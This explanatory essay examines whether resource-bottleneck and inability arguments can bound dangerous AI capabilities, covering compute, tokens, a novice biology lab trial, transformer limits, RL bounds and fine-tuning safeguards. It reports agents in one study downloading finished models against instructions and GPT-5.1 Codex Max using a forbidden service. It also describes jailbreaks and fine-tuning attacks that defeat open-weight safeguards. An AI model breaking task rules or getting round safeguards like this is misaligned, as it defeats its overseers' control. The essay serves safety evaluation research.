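The estimate for GPT-4 is what one company spent, so it is an example of ĉ and not of c*. Training methods also improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level falls threefold every year, which is roughly the pace that studies of earlier language models have suggested. The number of years n until the budget is large enough is then given by 3ⁿ = 560,000:

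n = ln(560,000) / ln(3) ≈ 12

If efficiency doubled every year, closing the gap would take 19 years, and if it rose tenfold every year, less than six. If efficiency tripled every year and the builder's supply of chips also doubled, the gap would close in about seven and a half years, because the two factors multiply.

The twelve years also start from 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4. If the threefold trend has held since then, the shortfall in 2026 is a factor of about 7,000 and will close around 2034. A gap that large is still good evidence that nobody will train such a model from scratch on one chip in ten hours this year.

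A builder with a budget of ten chip-hours can have a model as good as GPT-4 by downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss, which beats the original GPT-4 on most tests and runs on a single H100. OpenAI spent 2.1 million chip-hours training it, 210,000 times the builder's budget, but the builder doesn't have to repeat that training.

The agents in Rank and colleagues' study found this kind of route on their own. In early trials with simpler instructions, Claude downloaded a finished model instead of training the one it was given, as Kimi K2.5 did later. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules forbade using OpenAI's service to generate training data. After several more hours of failed training, it used the service anyway to have another OpenAI model write examples.

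Even the runs that obeyed the rules started from models that had already been trained. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, training a model with 4 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ operations, or around 2,700 times the budget, so the agents probably couldn't have produced even their small base models from scratch. The chip budget also left out the computation that ran the agents. In one run of 9 hours and 20 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 worked on its developer's computers, and Rank and colleagues paid $4.62 for that use.

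A narrower target can also need far less computation than a broad one. Rank and colleagues note that official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours, but the agents' function-calling results show that this figure is a poor guide to how much computation a specialist model needs.

### The fewest tokens a task has taken

A fixed token budget can also look like a bottleneck. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any AI agent had used to complete the task with the time a skilled human would need. Tasks that take people longer tended to require more tokens, although individual tasks varied a good deal. Since this pattern appears even in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI suggests that it comes from the work the tasks require, and not just from agents wasting tokens. The 30-million-token minimum on The Last Ones, which would take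 a human expert 20 hours, fits this pattern.

Bigger tasks take more work for AI systems, much as they do for people, as Redwood Research explains in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Over a certain range, an AI system's cost stays at a constant fraction of the human cost. Beyond that range, each further improvement takes more and more computation. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues report in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens needed for success on an individual task varies little on a logarithmic scale. This would help explain why a task can seem to require a characteristic number of tokens.

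A firm minimum would help a developer that runs a model on its own servers. The developer could limit each user to 10 million tokens and argue that nobody could use the model to complete an attack like The Last Ones. But the limit would have to hold for each attacker, who might open several accounts and carry notes between them. Tokens are also hardly scarce, at the prices AISI paid, for someone who can buy them freely.

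The minimum can also fall. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer output tokens to solve tasks on four of six benchmarks, including AISI's narrow cyber tasks. The result was similar when they compared only tasks that every model had solved. They found no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. AISI cautions that the minimum may change as models improve, or in fields where agents can find shorter ways to do the work.

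The data are also limited to tasks that some agent has solved. Safety cases are often about unsolved tasks, which have no observed minimum, so someone has to extrapolate.

AISI fits a power law in which the tokens needed are proportional to human time raised to a power b, and estimates b at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long would then need ten times as many tokens if b = 1, or five times as many if b = 0.7. AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions. A thousandfold rise between a minute and an hour would require b to be about 1.7, so these figures don't obviously agree. Loose rounding may explain the difference, but AISI describes the detailed work as forthcoming, and until it appears the formula is a poor basis for predicting the minimum number of tokens any particular task needs.

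Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, fitted the same kind of formula to 50 problems from a website where people solve mathematical puzzles by writing programs. They were testing the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that machines fall behind people as problems get harder, which would make b greater than 1. They measured the machine's token use as all the tokens it generated on a problem, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. For human time, they used the five fastest solvers.

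They found b below 1 for 20 of 25 model configurations. Among the four strongest base models they highlight, b ranged from 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.81 for GPT-5.2. If these trends continued, a problem that took people 100 times as long would require about 9 times as many tokens with Gemini and about 42 times as many with GPT-5.2. How token use grows therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and a minimum extrapolated from one model could be far too high for another.

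These fits measure the average cost of a success, not the cost of the cheapest one, so they don't directly check AISI's result. They also include only problems that a model solved at least half the time, and costs might rise faster on harder problems. When Holmes and Schmitt rechecked three models with lower success rates allowed, they did find higher values of b, but all were still below 1.

### Hands-on skill in the laboratory

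Some bottleneck arguments are about a skill, not a quantity. A common one is that a language model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus, because laboratory work takes practical skills that nobody can learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help novices with this kind of work.

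They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that represented the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Biologists use this virus to carry genes into cells, and it isn't known to cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory.

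Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models and 77 who could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

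Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, after seeing the data. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate decrease in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

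Nine people completed the core tasks without a teacher, and five of them had no language model either. This counts against the idea that every route needs a trained biologist to pass on the skill in person. But the trial was easier than a real project. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to do a whole project from beginning to end.

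The trial also showed that experts can misjudge which step is hard. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult, but 55% of the internet group and 69% of the language-model group succeeded. Assembling DNA was much harder than expected. Language models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for it, so part of the difficulty was analysis that better software could do, rather than manual skill. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer such errors.

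In a related study, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high, the second by a factor of five. Someone who relied on experts would have put the bottleneck at the wrong step and wrongly expected a large benefit from the models.

### Why the trial did not set an upper bound

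The trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A much larger trial would have narrowed the interval, but it would still have measured an average, and an upper bound has to cover the person who gets the most out of a model. If the models had enabled one more participant to succeed, the success rate in the group with model access would have risen from 5.2% to 6.5%, still slightly below the other group's. If one successful person is enough to cause the harm, that participant could matter more than the average.

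The participants' use of the models also varied widely, from almost none to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, and 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, which is some evidence that more of the same use wouldn't have helped. It isn't evidence about people better trained to use the models, or about specialised scaffolds.

More time might also have changed the result. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Some people in that group might have finished with another eight weeks, or they might have got stuck at the same late steps as everyone else.

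The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", or of what people could do with added tools such as laboratory automation. The upper end of their interval, 2.62, limits only the estimated average effect of those models on novices working under the trial's conditions, not what the best route could achieve.

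### How a shortage disappears

A builder who is short of one resource may be able to use more of another. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that cutting training computation by a factor of 10 requires about 25 (10¹·⁴) times as much computation when the model runs. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that this trade could undermine rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

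Using more computation per task can make up for only so much missing training. MIRI finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training do better for any given number of tokens. Larger models also gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks. A builder might therefore make up for a tenfold shortage of training, but could hardly make up for a 560,000-fold one. At the same exchange rate, that would take about 100 million times as much computation per task, far beyond what MIRI's data could support.

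Running a model with extra computation can also produce training data for a better model, as MIRI points out. A bottleneck argument that counts only training computation would leave out the computation used to produce that data, just as the ten-hour budget left out the resources that went into the agents and their base models. This is another reason for a claim to specify which finished models, data and services the builder may use.

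Publication of a model or tool can suddenly make an observed minimum out of date. The twelve-year calculation assumed steady progress, which may be reasonable for training from scratch. But obtaining a model at GPT-4's level took millions of chip-hours until a company published the weights of one, and then it took only a download. A developer who relies on an observed minimum therefore has to reconsider the argument when someone releases a relevant model or tool, rather than wait for the date that the trend predicts. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that the tasks new models unlock are hard to predict, so past trends are a poor guide to which tasks will become possible next.

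A missed route is harder to guard against, but a red team can look for one directly. The developer can ask the team to build the dangerous thing with unlimited money, time and expert help, keeping only the limit on the supposedly scarce resource. If the team succeeds, at least one route works within that limit, and the developer has to show separately that it exceeds the rest of the budget. If the team fails despite these advantages, the argument becomes more convincing, although the team may still have overlooked a route that works.

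## What can be proved about a single route?

The domino proof covers every arrangement at once. No general method produces proofs like that for programs, and two results from the theory of computation help explain why. Mathematicians can still prove limits on one route at a time if they state exactly what the route may use.

### Why there is no general method

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. Most strings have high complexity because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

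In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that proofs can almost never confirm this for a particular string. Take any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. There is then a number L such that no proof from those axioms shows, for any specific string, that its complexity is greater than L. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the axioms could prove statements of the form "string x has complexity greater than n" for every n, however large.
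2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one with a conclusion of this form for some chosen n, and prints x.
3. This program has to contain only a proof checker and the number n, so its length is a constant plus about log₂ n bits.
4. For large n, that is much less than n. A program shorter than n bits therefore prints x, which contradicts the proof it found.

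Chaitin's theorem covers programs that print one exact output, with no limit on how long they run. A resource budget does limit running time, so in principle we could find out whether any short program prints that output by running them all for the time allowed. But there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits (just 125 characters of text), too many to run in practice.

The other obstacle concerns circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits. Another counting argument shows that most functions of n bits need roughly 2ⁿ/n gates. The proven minimums for specific practical problems, such as scheduling or code-breaking, are tiny. The best lower bound proved so far for any problem whose solutions are easy to check is about 3.1n gates. That is about 3,100 gates for a 1,000-bit input, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed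 in the 1990s that a large family of proof techniques cannot do much better if certain kinds of encryption are secure.

Neither result rules out proofs about a restricted route. Sorting five names by comparing two at a time takes at least seven comparisons in the worst case, because five names can come in 120 orders and six yes-or-no answers distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 of them. The proof covers every sorting method that relies only on comparisons, including methods nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't cover sorting the numbers 1 to 5 by putting each one straight into its numbered place.

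### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces one token per pass. In each pass, the input goes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. This limits how many steps can depend on one another within a pass.

Complexity theorists describe the limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates may include threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that in one pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of bits in each internal number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Roughly, a threshold circuit of fixed depth can do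 all the arithmetic in one layer, including adding up a long list of numbers, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth.

*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precision than any real model uses. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers that answer without intermediate steps place them inside TC⁰. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* suggests that other designs will probably have similar limits, because developers can train models at very large scale only if most of the computation runs in parallel.

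The limit might exclude a shuffling problem in which the model reads a list of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row and has to give their final order. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this kind of problem as widely conjectured to lie outside TC⁰. If the conjecture is true, no transformer can solve the problem in one pass for lists of every length. Nobody has proved the conjecture, because a proof would require a stronger lower bound on circuits than anyone has found.

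We would learn little even from a proof about lists of realistic length. A model could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers, so it might have enough depth for either list if each round took only a few layers. The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, and it doesn't give a length at which any particular model must fail.

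The model can avoid the limit altogether by writing down the order of the cups after each instruction. Each step is then easy, and the next pass can read the result. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such written steps add for an input of n tokens, given small changes to how the network rescales its internal numbers:

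| Written steps | What a transformer can then solve |
| --- | --- |
| About log n | Only slightly more than with no steps |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that T written steps are enough for a transformer to compute anything that a circuit of T gates can compute. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can carry out any computation. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

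A limit on written steps still restricts what a transformer can solve. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps, relative to the length of the input, lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports work that calculates the minimum number of steps for various standard algorithmic problems. A proven minimum would be much firmer than the lowest token counts AISI has observed.

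A developer who caps the number of written steps would still have to consider routes that do the work outside those steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly without writing anything down. They can match the deterministic computations of a written chain using as many repetitions as the chain has steps. A model can also write a short program that follows the instructions for the cups. The model runs once for each token of the program, and an ordinary processor then carries out a million instructions without the model.

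### Rewards for successes that never happen

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic checker marks each attempt right (1) or wrong (0), and training makes the right ones more likely. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this fails when no attempt is right. The most common training method compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

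This gives a simple bound for a builder who trains only on the final task. Let p be the model's chance of success on one attempt, and N the number of attempts. The model doesn't change until it first succeeds, so the chance is p every time, and

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ N × p

With p = 10⁻⁹ and a million attempts, the chance of any success is at most 10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.001, or 0.1%. Otherwise, the builder ends up with the model she started with.

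Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model gives every permitted answer of finite length a probability above zero. The bound therefore never rules out success completely. A builder who could make three billion attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Using the bound also requires an upper bound on p, and establishing one as low as 10⁻⁹ from failed runs would take about three billion attempts. A tester who has a correct answer could instead calculate the probability that the model writes it. If the answer is 100 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, the answer's probability is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. But p is the total probability of all correct answers in all possible wordings, so the probability of one of them is only a lower bound on p.

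### Does the base model limit the trained one?

Some researchers have proposed a much stronger limit, that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

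A model that guesses often enough will sometimes get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 problems at least once but in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. They concluded that the abilities of the trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model", and used the base model's score with 256 attempts as a stand-in for an upper bound.

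That score is a lower bound on what the base model could do with more attempts, so a trained model could exceed it without doing anything the base model could never do. Yue and colleagues accept that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would include a correct answer. They also found that distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, can add abilities the base model lacked.

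The main evidence on the other side in 2025 came from ProRL, a training method that continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. Its developers claimed that it expanded the range of problems a model could solve. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested two of the resulting models on about 3,400 questions, with thousands of attempts per question in most cases. The later model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved.

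On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved every puzzle with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other tasks, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

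Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a question has a success rate of 1/n, n attempts include at least one success about 63% of the time, so two identical models would disagree on almost half of such questions. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain a split of 175 to 48. Wu and colleagues also trained another base model in two ways on the same data. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of solvable problems on four of six benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it on none.

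*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a 27-billion-parameter model that turns descriptions of what a program should do into conditions a computer can check. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The trained model scored higher with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256.

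So the base model's score with a few hundred attempts is not a general upper bound on what training can achieve, although it was higher than the trained model's score for many of the models tested in 2025. The result in *AuXSpec* is also compatible with the sampling bound. A problem that the starting model failed 256 times could still have a success rate of 1%, and a training run with tens of thousands of attempts would then produce hundreds of successes. None of these experiments tested a task with a success rate anywhere near 10⁻⁹.

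### Easier tasks on the way

A builder can get past the sampling bound by rewarding something easier than the final task. Suppose the task has three steps, and the model gets each one right once in a thousand attempts. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole task once in a billion attempts. If the builder can check each step separately, she can expect about one success per thousand attempts at each step. If training on those successes raises the success rate for each step to 50%, the model completes the whole task one time in eight and can start learning from complete solutions.

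Wu and colleagues suggest something similar for the tasks on which the ProRL model kept its lead. The base model could often carry out individual operations, such as giving one point of a graph a valid colour, but rarely combined them into a complete answer. Rewarding the rare complete answers may have made it combine them more reliably. They offer this as a hypothesis, along with the simpler one that training taught the model the answer format the checker expected. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on tasks in a set order can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

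A checker that gives partial credit has the same effect as intermediate tasks, and for most software the number of tests passed can serve as partial credit. Demonstrations avoid the problem more directly, because the model no longer has to find the first success by itself. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, one good demonstration was often as effective as thousands of graded attempts. The sampling bound is therefore useful only when the builder has no demonstrations, no partial credit and no way to break up the task, and few real tasks meet those conditions.

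### Ten thousand answers of one bit each

Even a builder who sees some successes learns only a limited amount from them. If each attempt produces one pass-or-fail result and the builder learns from nothing else, 10,000 attempts carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. They carry much less if most attempts fail. At a success rate of 1%, each result carries about 0.08 bits on average, so all 10,000 carry about 800 bits.

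For example, suppose the product must contain 1,000 random ten-digit numbers that appear nowhere in the model or the builder's other materials. The numbers hold m ≈ 33,200 bits of information, and the builder receives b = 10,000 results.

1. Fix the random choices that the training program makes. The finished product then depends only on the record of results.
2. There are at most 2ᵇ possible records, so there are at most 2ᵇ possible products.
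3. Each product contains one particular list of numbers, which is correct with probability 2⁻ᵐ.
4. The chance that any of them is correct is therefore at most 2ᵇ⁻ᵐ, or about 2⁻²³²⁰⁰.

This holds for every training method, but only if the numbers are random and unknown. Real jobs mostly require knowledge and skills that are already in a language model's training data, and a few bits may be enough to elicit them.

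Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how few are needed. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7.6 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 7,500 school mathematics problems. Instead of adjusting all the parameters, they changed each weight matrix W according to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training changes only the few numbers v, which many parts of the model share. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised the model's score on new problems of the same kind from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. The training run produced 90,000 pass-or-fail results, but the final change to the model holds only 208 bits.

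The gain from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much the model's mathematics improved. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues list the same model at 88.2% on the same benchmark before training, using a baseline from other researchers, and training 13 numbers raised the score only to 91.8%. Across six benchmarks that include harder tests, with more room for improvement, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2. The 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, were therefore enough for about two thirds of the gain from full training.

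Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems during their original training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. All the tests were in mathematics, so other skills may respond differently.

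*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds a similar pattern across other kinds of task and several model families. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These figures are upper bounds on the number of parameters needed, since fewer might be enough if they were chosen better.

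*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) helps explain how so little information can have such a large effect. It measures how many bits a model needs to encode the answers in its training data while it is still learning, then subtracts the number needed after training. The difference estimates how much the model learned that also applies to new cases. One example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. If a model is undecided between two rules that give opposite answers to every question, the answer to one question carries a single bit but determines the answers to all the others.

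*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Sometimes a few bits from a single example are enough. Limiting the information a builder receives therefore doesn't limit how far the score can rise. To use the information bound, a developer would have to show that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, which is close to what the developer set out to prove in the safety case.

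A builder can also get more than one bit of information at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries up to about 16.6 bits, so a written demonstration of 600 tokens could carry as much information as all 10,000 results. Error messages, web pages and downloaded models carry even more.

### A claim to bound capability from both sides

Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, gives a more ambitious method, which encloses everything a system can do within a budget between an inner and an outer bound. With two yes-or-no questions, for example, each way of using the system corresponds to a point (x, y), where x is its chance of answering the first question correctly and y is its chance of answering the second correctly.

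Suppose testers have found ways of using the system that reach (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7). Choosing between the two at random reaches every point on the line between them. These points form the inner bound. Suppose the testers also know that nothing within the budget exceeds 0.7 on the first question or 0.8 on the second. The rectangle below those limits is the outer bound. If a new task gives the first question three quarters of the marks, the best possible score is at least 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 57.5%, and at most 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 72.5%.

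Liu's theorem extends this to any finite number of situations and possible actions. Testers add probes, which are tasks that weight the situations and actions differently, until the outer bound approaches the inner one. The geometry is standard, but it is difficult for the testers to know that nothing exceeds 0.7.

Liu assumes that for each probe we already have a method of using the system that comes within a known distance, ε, of the best possible one. Finding such a method and knowing how close it comes is the elicitation problem itself. The theorem assumes upper bounds on many tasks and shows what they imply for other tasks.

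The required accuracy is also high. Suppose there are ten equally common situations with two possible actions in each, and the testers want the outer bound to lie within δ = 0.1 of the truth. Liu's formula requires ε to be less than 0.1 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.0025, on a scale from 0 to 1. It guarantees success with about 3.5 × 10²² probes, and even if ε were zero, each probe would need about 18 million fresh trials for 95% confidence overall. Better probes could reduce these numbers, but Liu also proves that the number of probes needed for high precision grows exponentially with the number of situations.

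The assumption that situations and actions are finite holds for a multiple-choice exam, but not for building a program or planning an attack. For open-ended work, where the same situation almost never comes up twice, Liu proves that no finite number of probes reduces the worst-case error below 0.5. A tester can already guarantee that figure without any probes by assuming that the system acts at random. This result is too pessimistic for real models, which usually perform similarly on similar tasks, but the theorem has no assumption that would let a tester use that similarity.

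When some situations do recur, testers can cover the common ones and accept some error on the rest. But Liu measures that error as an average over ordinary use, so one dangerous request in a million barely affects the average.

The bounds also apply only to one system with fixed information, tools and ways of turning resources into decisions. In Liu's scheme, fine-tuning a model or giving it a new tool can change the set of things to bound. A developer worried about every construction route would therefore have to work out the bounds again for each modified system, including those nobody has thought of.

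Another of Liu's theorems gives an upper bound without relying on any near-best methods. If a system cannot distinguish two equally likely situations that call for opposite answers, it is right at most half the time on average, however long it reasons. For example, a model told only that a coin has landed cannot do better than 50% at saying which side is up. The bound no longer applies if the model is also given a photograph of the coin.

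## Do measured limits on fine-tuning hold?

Proofs about training hold only under conditions that few real jobs meet, so a developer who plans to publish a model's weights may measure a limit instead. The developer removes some dangerous knowledge from a model, or keeps the model from learning it, and then fine-tunes the model on that subject to see how much training brings the knowledge back. If it doesn't come back, the developer can claim that the model will not regain it within a stated number of training steps or tokens. (In each step, the training program adjusts the model's parameters once, using a batch of examples.)

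This is an inability argument with an explicit budget for one kind of route, fine-tuning. Let s₀ be the score of a similar model that has the knowledge. The claim is that every fine-tuning run r that uses at most N tokens leaves the model with a score s(r) < s₀. This is much narrower than a claim about all construction routes, but it still covers every run within the budget. Two runs of the same length can use different texts, or adjust the parameters by larger or smaller amounts at each step, and a tester can try only a few of the combinations.

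### A safeguard that depended on the set-up

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues trained models against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that real attacks would fail to restore dangerous knowledge. They called their method the first to be "robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider".

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined such safeguards a few months later in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that ordinary changes to the fine-tuning set-up could alter the result, and they warned against relying too much on these methods in their current state.

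A larger budget doesn't seem to explain the difference. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the largest runs in earlier studies. Tamirisa and colleagues used up to 500 steps, with up to 128 examples per step. Qi and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps, with up to 64 examples per step. Multiplying the maximums gives 64,000 examples for each study. Some of Qi's runs were also much longer than they needed to be. The original tests therefore probably covered too few training settings, and longer runs might not have revealed the problem.

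*TamperBench* (2026) addresses this weakness by trying a range of training settings for each combination of attack and model. Current safeguards added after a model's initial training largely failed in those tests. An attacker may not need to fine-tune at all. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The jailbreaks raised the success rate of attacks on models with fine-tuning defences from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

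### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they chose biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They filtered the training data as follows:

1. A language model drew up a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted subjects.
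2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents passed.
3. The strong filter discarded the rest. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the last phase it sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which returned the ones it judged harmless.

The list was deliberately too broad. In a check that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

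O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. On a stricter version, in which the model never sees the options side by side, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strongly filtered model 24.4%, about what guessing would give. The average over four tests of general ability fell by only half a point.

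For the attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the WMDP papers about the unwanted subjects, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The choice of papers favoured the attacker, because the test questions came from the same collection. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, reports that the filtered models improved but still ended noticeably worse than the unfiltered model.

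O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Before fine-tuning, it did about as badly on WMDP-Bio as the filtered models, but a small amount of fine-tuning brought it back to its original level. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored much of its knowledge, while the filtered models gained nothing from it. Comparing a model's learning speed with that of a model that never had the knowledge therefore helps to show whether the knowledge was missing or only suppressed.

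Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no safeguard withstood fine-tuning and a helpful prompt together. The 305-million-token result therefore applies only to what a model can answer from memory. A builder who can supply the right document may not need to fine-tune.

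### What 305 million tokens amounts to

The step count overstates the size of the test. Its 10,000 steps are 20 times Tamirisa's 500, but at 16 examples per step they cover 160,000 examples, only 2.5 times Tamirisa's 64,000. The test's 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the tokens used in the model's original training.

O'Brien and colleagues made four fine-tuning runs on each model and plotted the average, whereas a builder would keep the best run. They tuned their attacks, but a small change to the training schedule made fine-tuning slightly more effective in a side experiment with models trained on false biology. They say that tests like theirs "can only offer a lower bound" on what an attacker could achieve.

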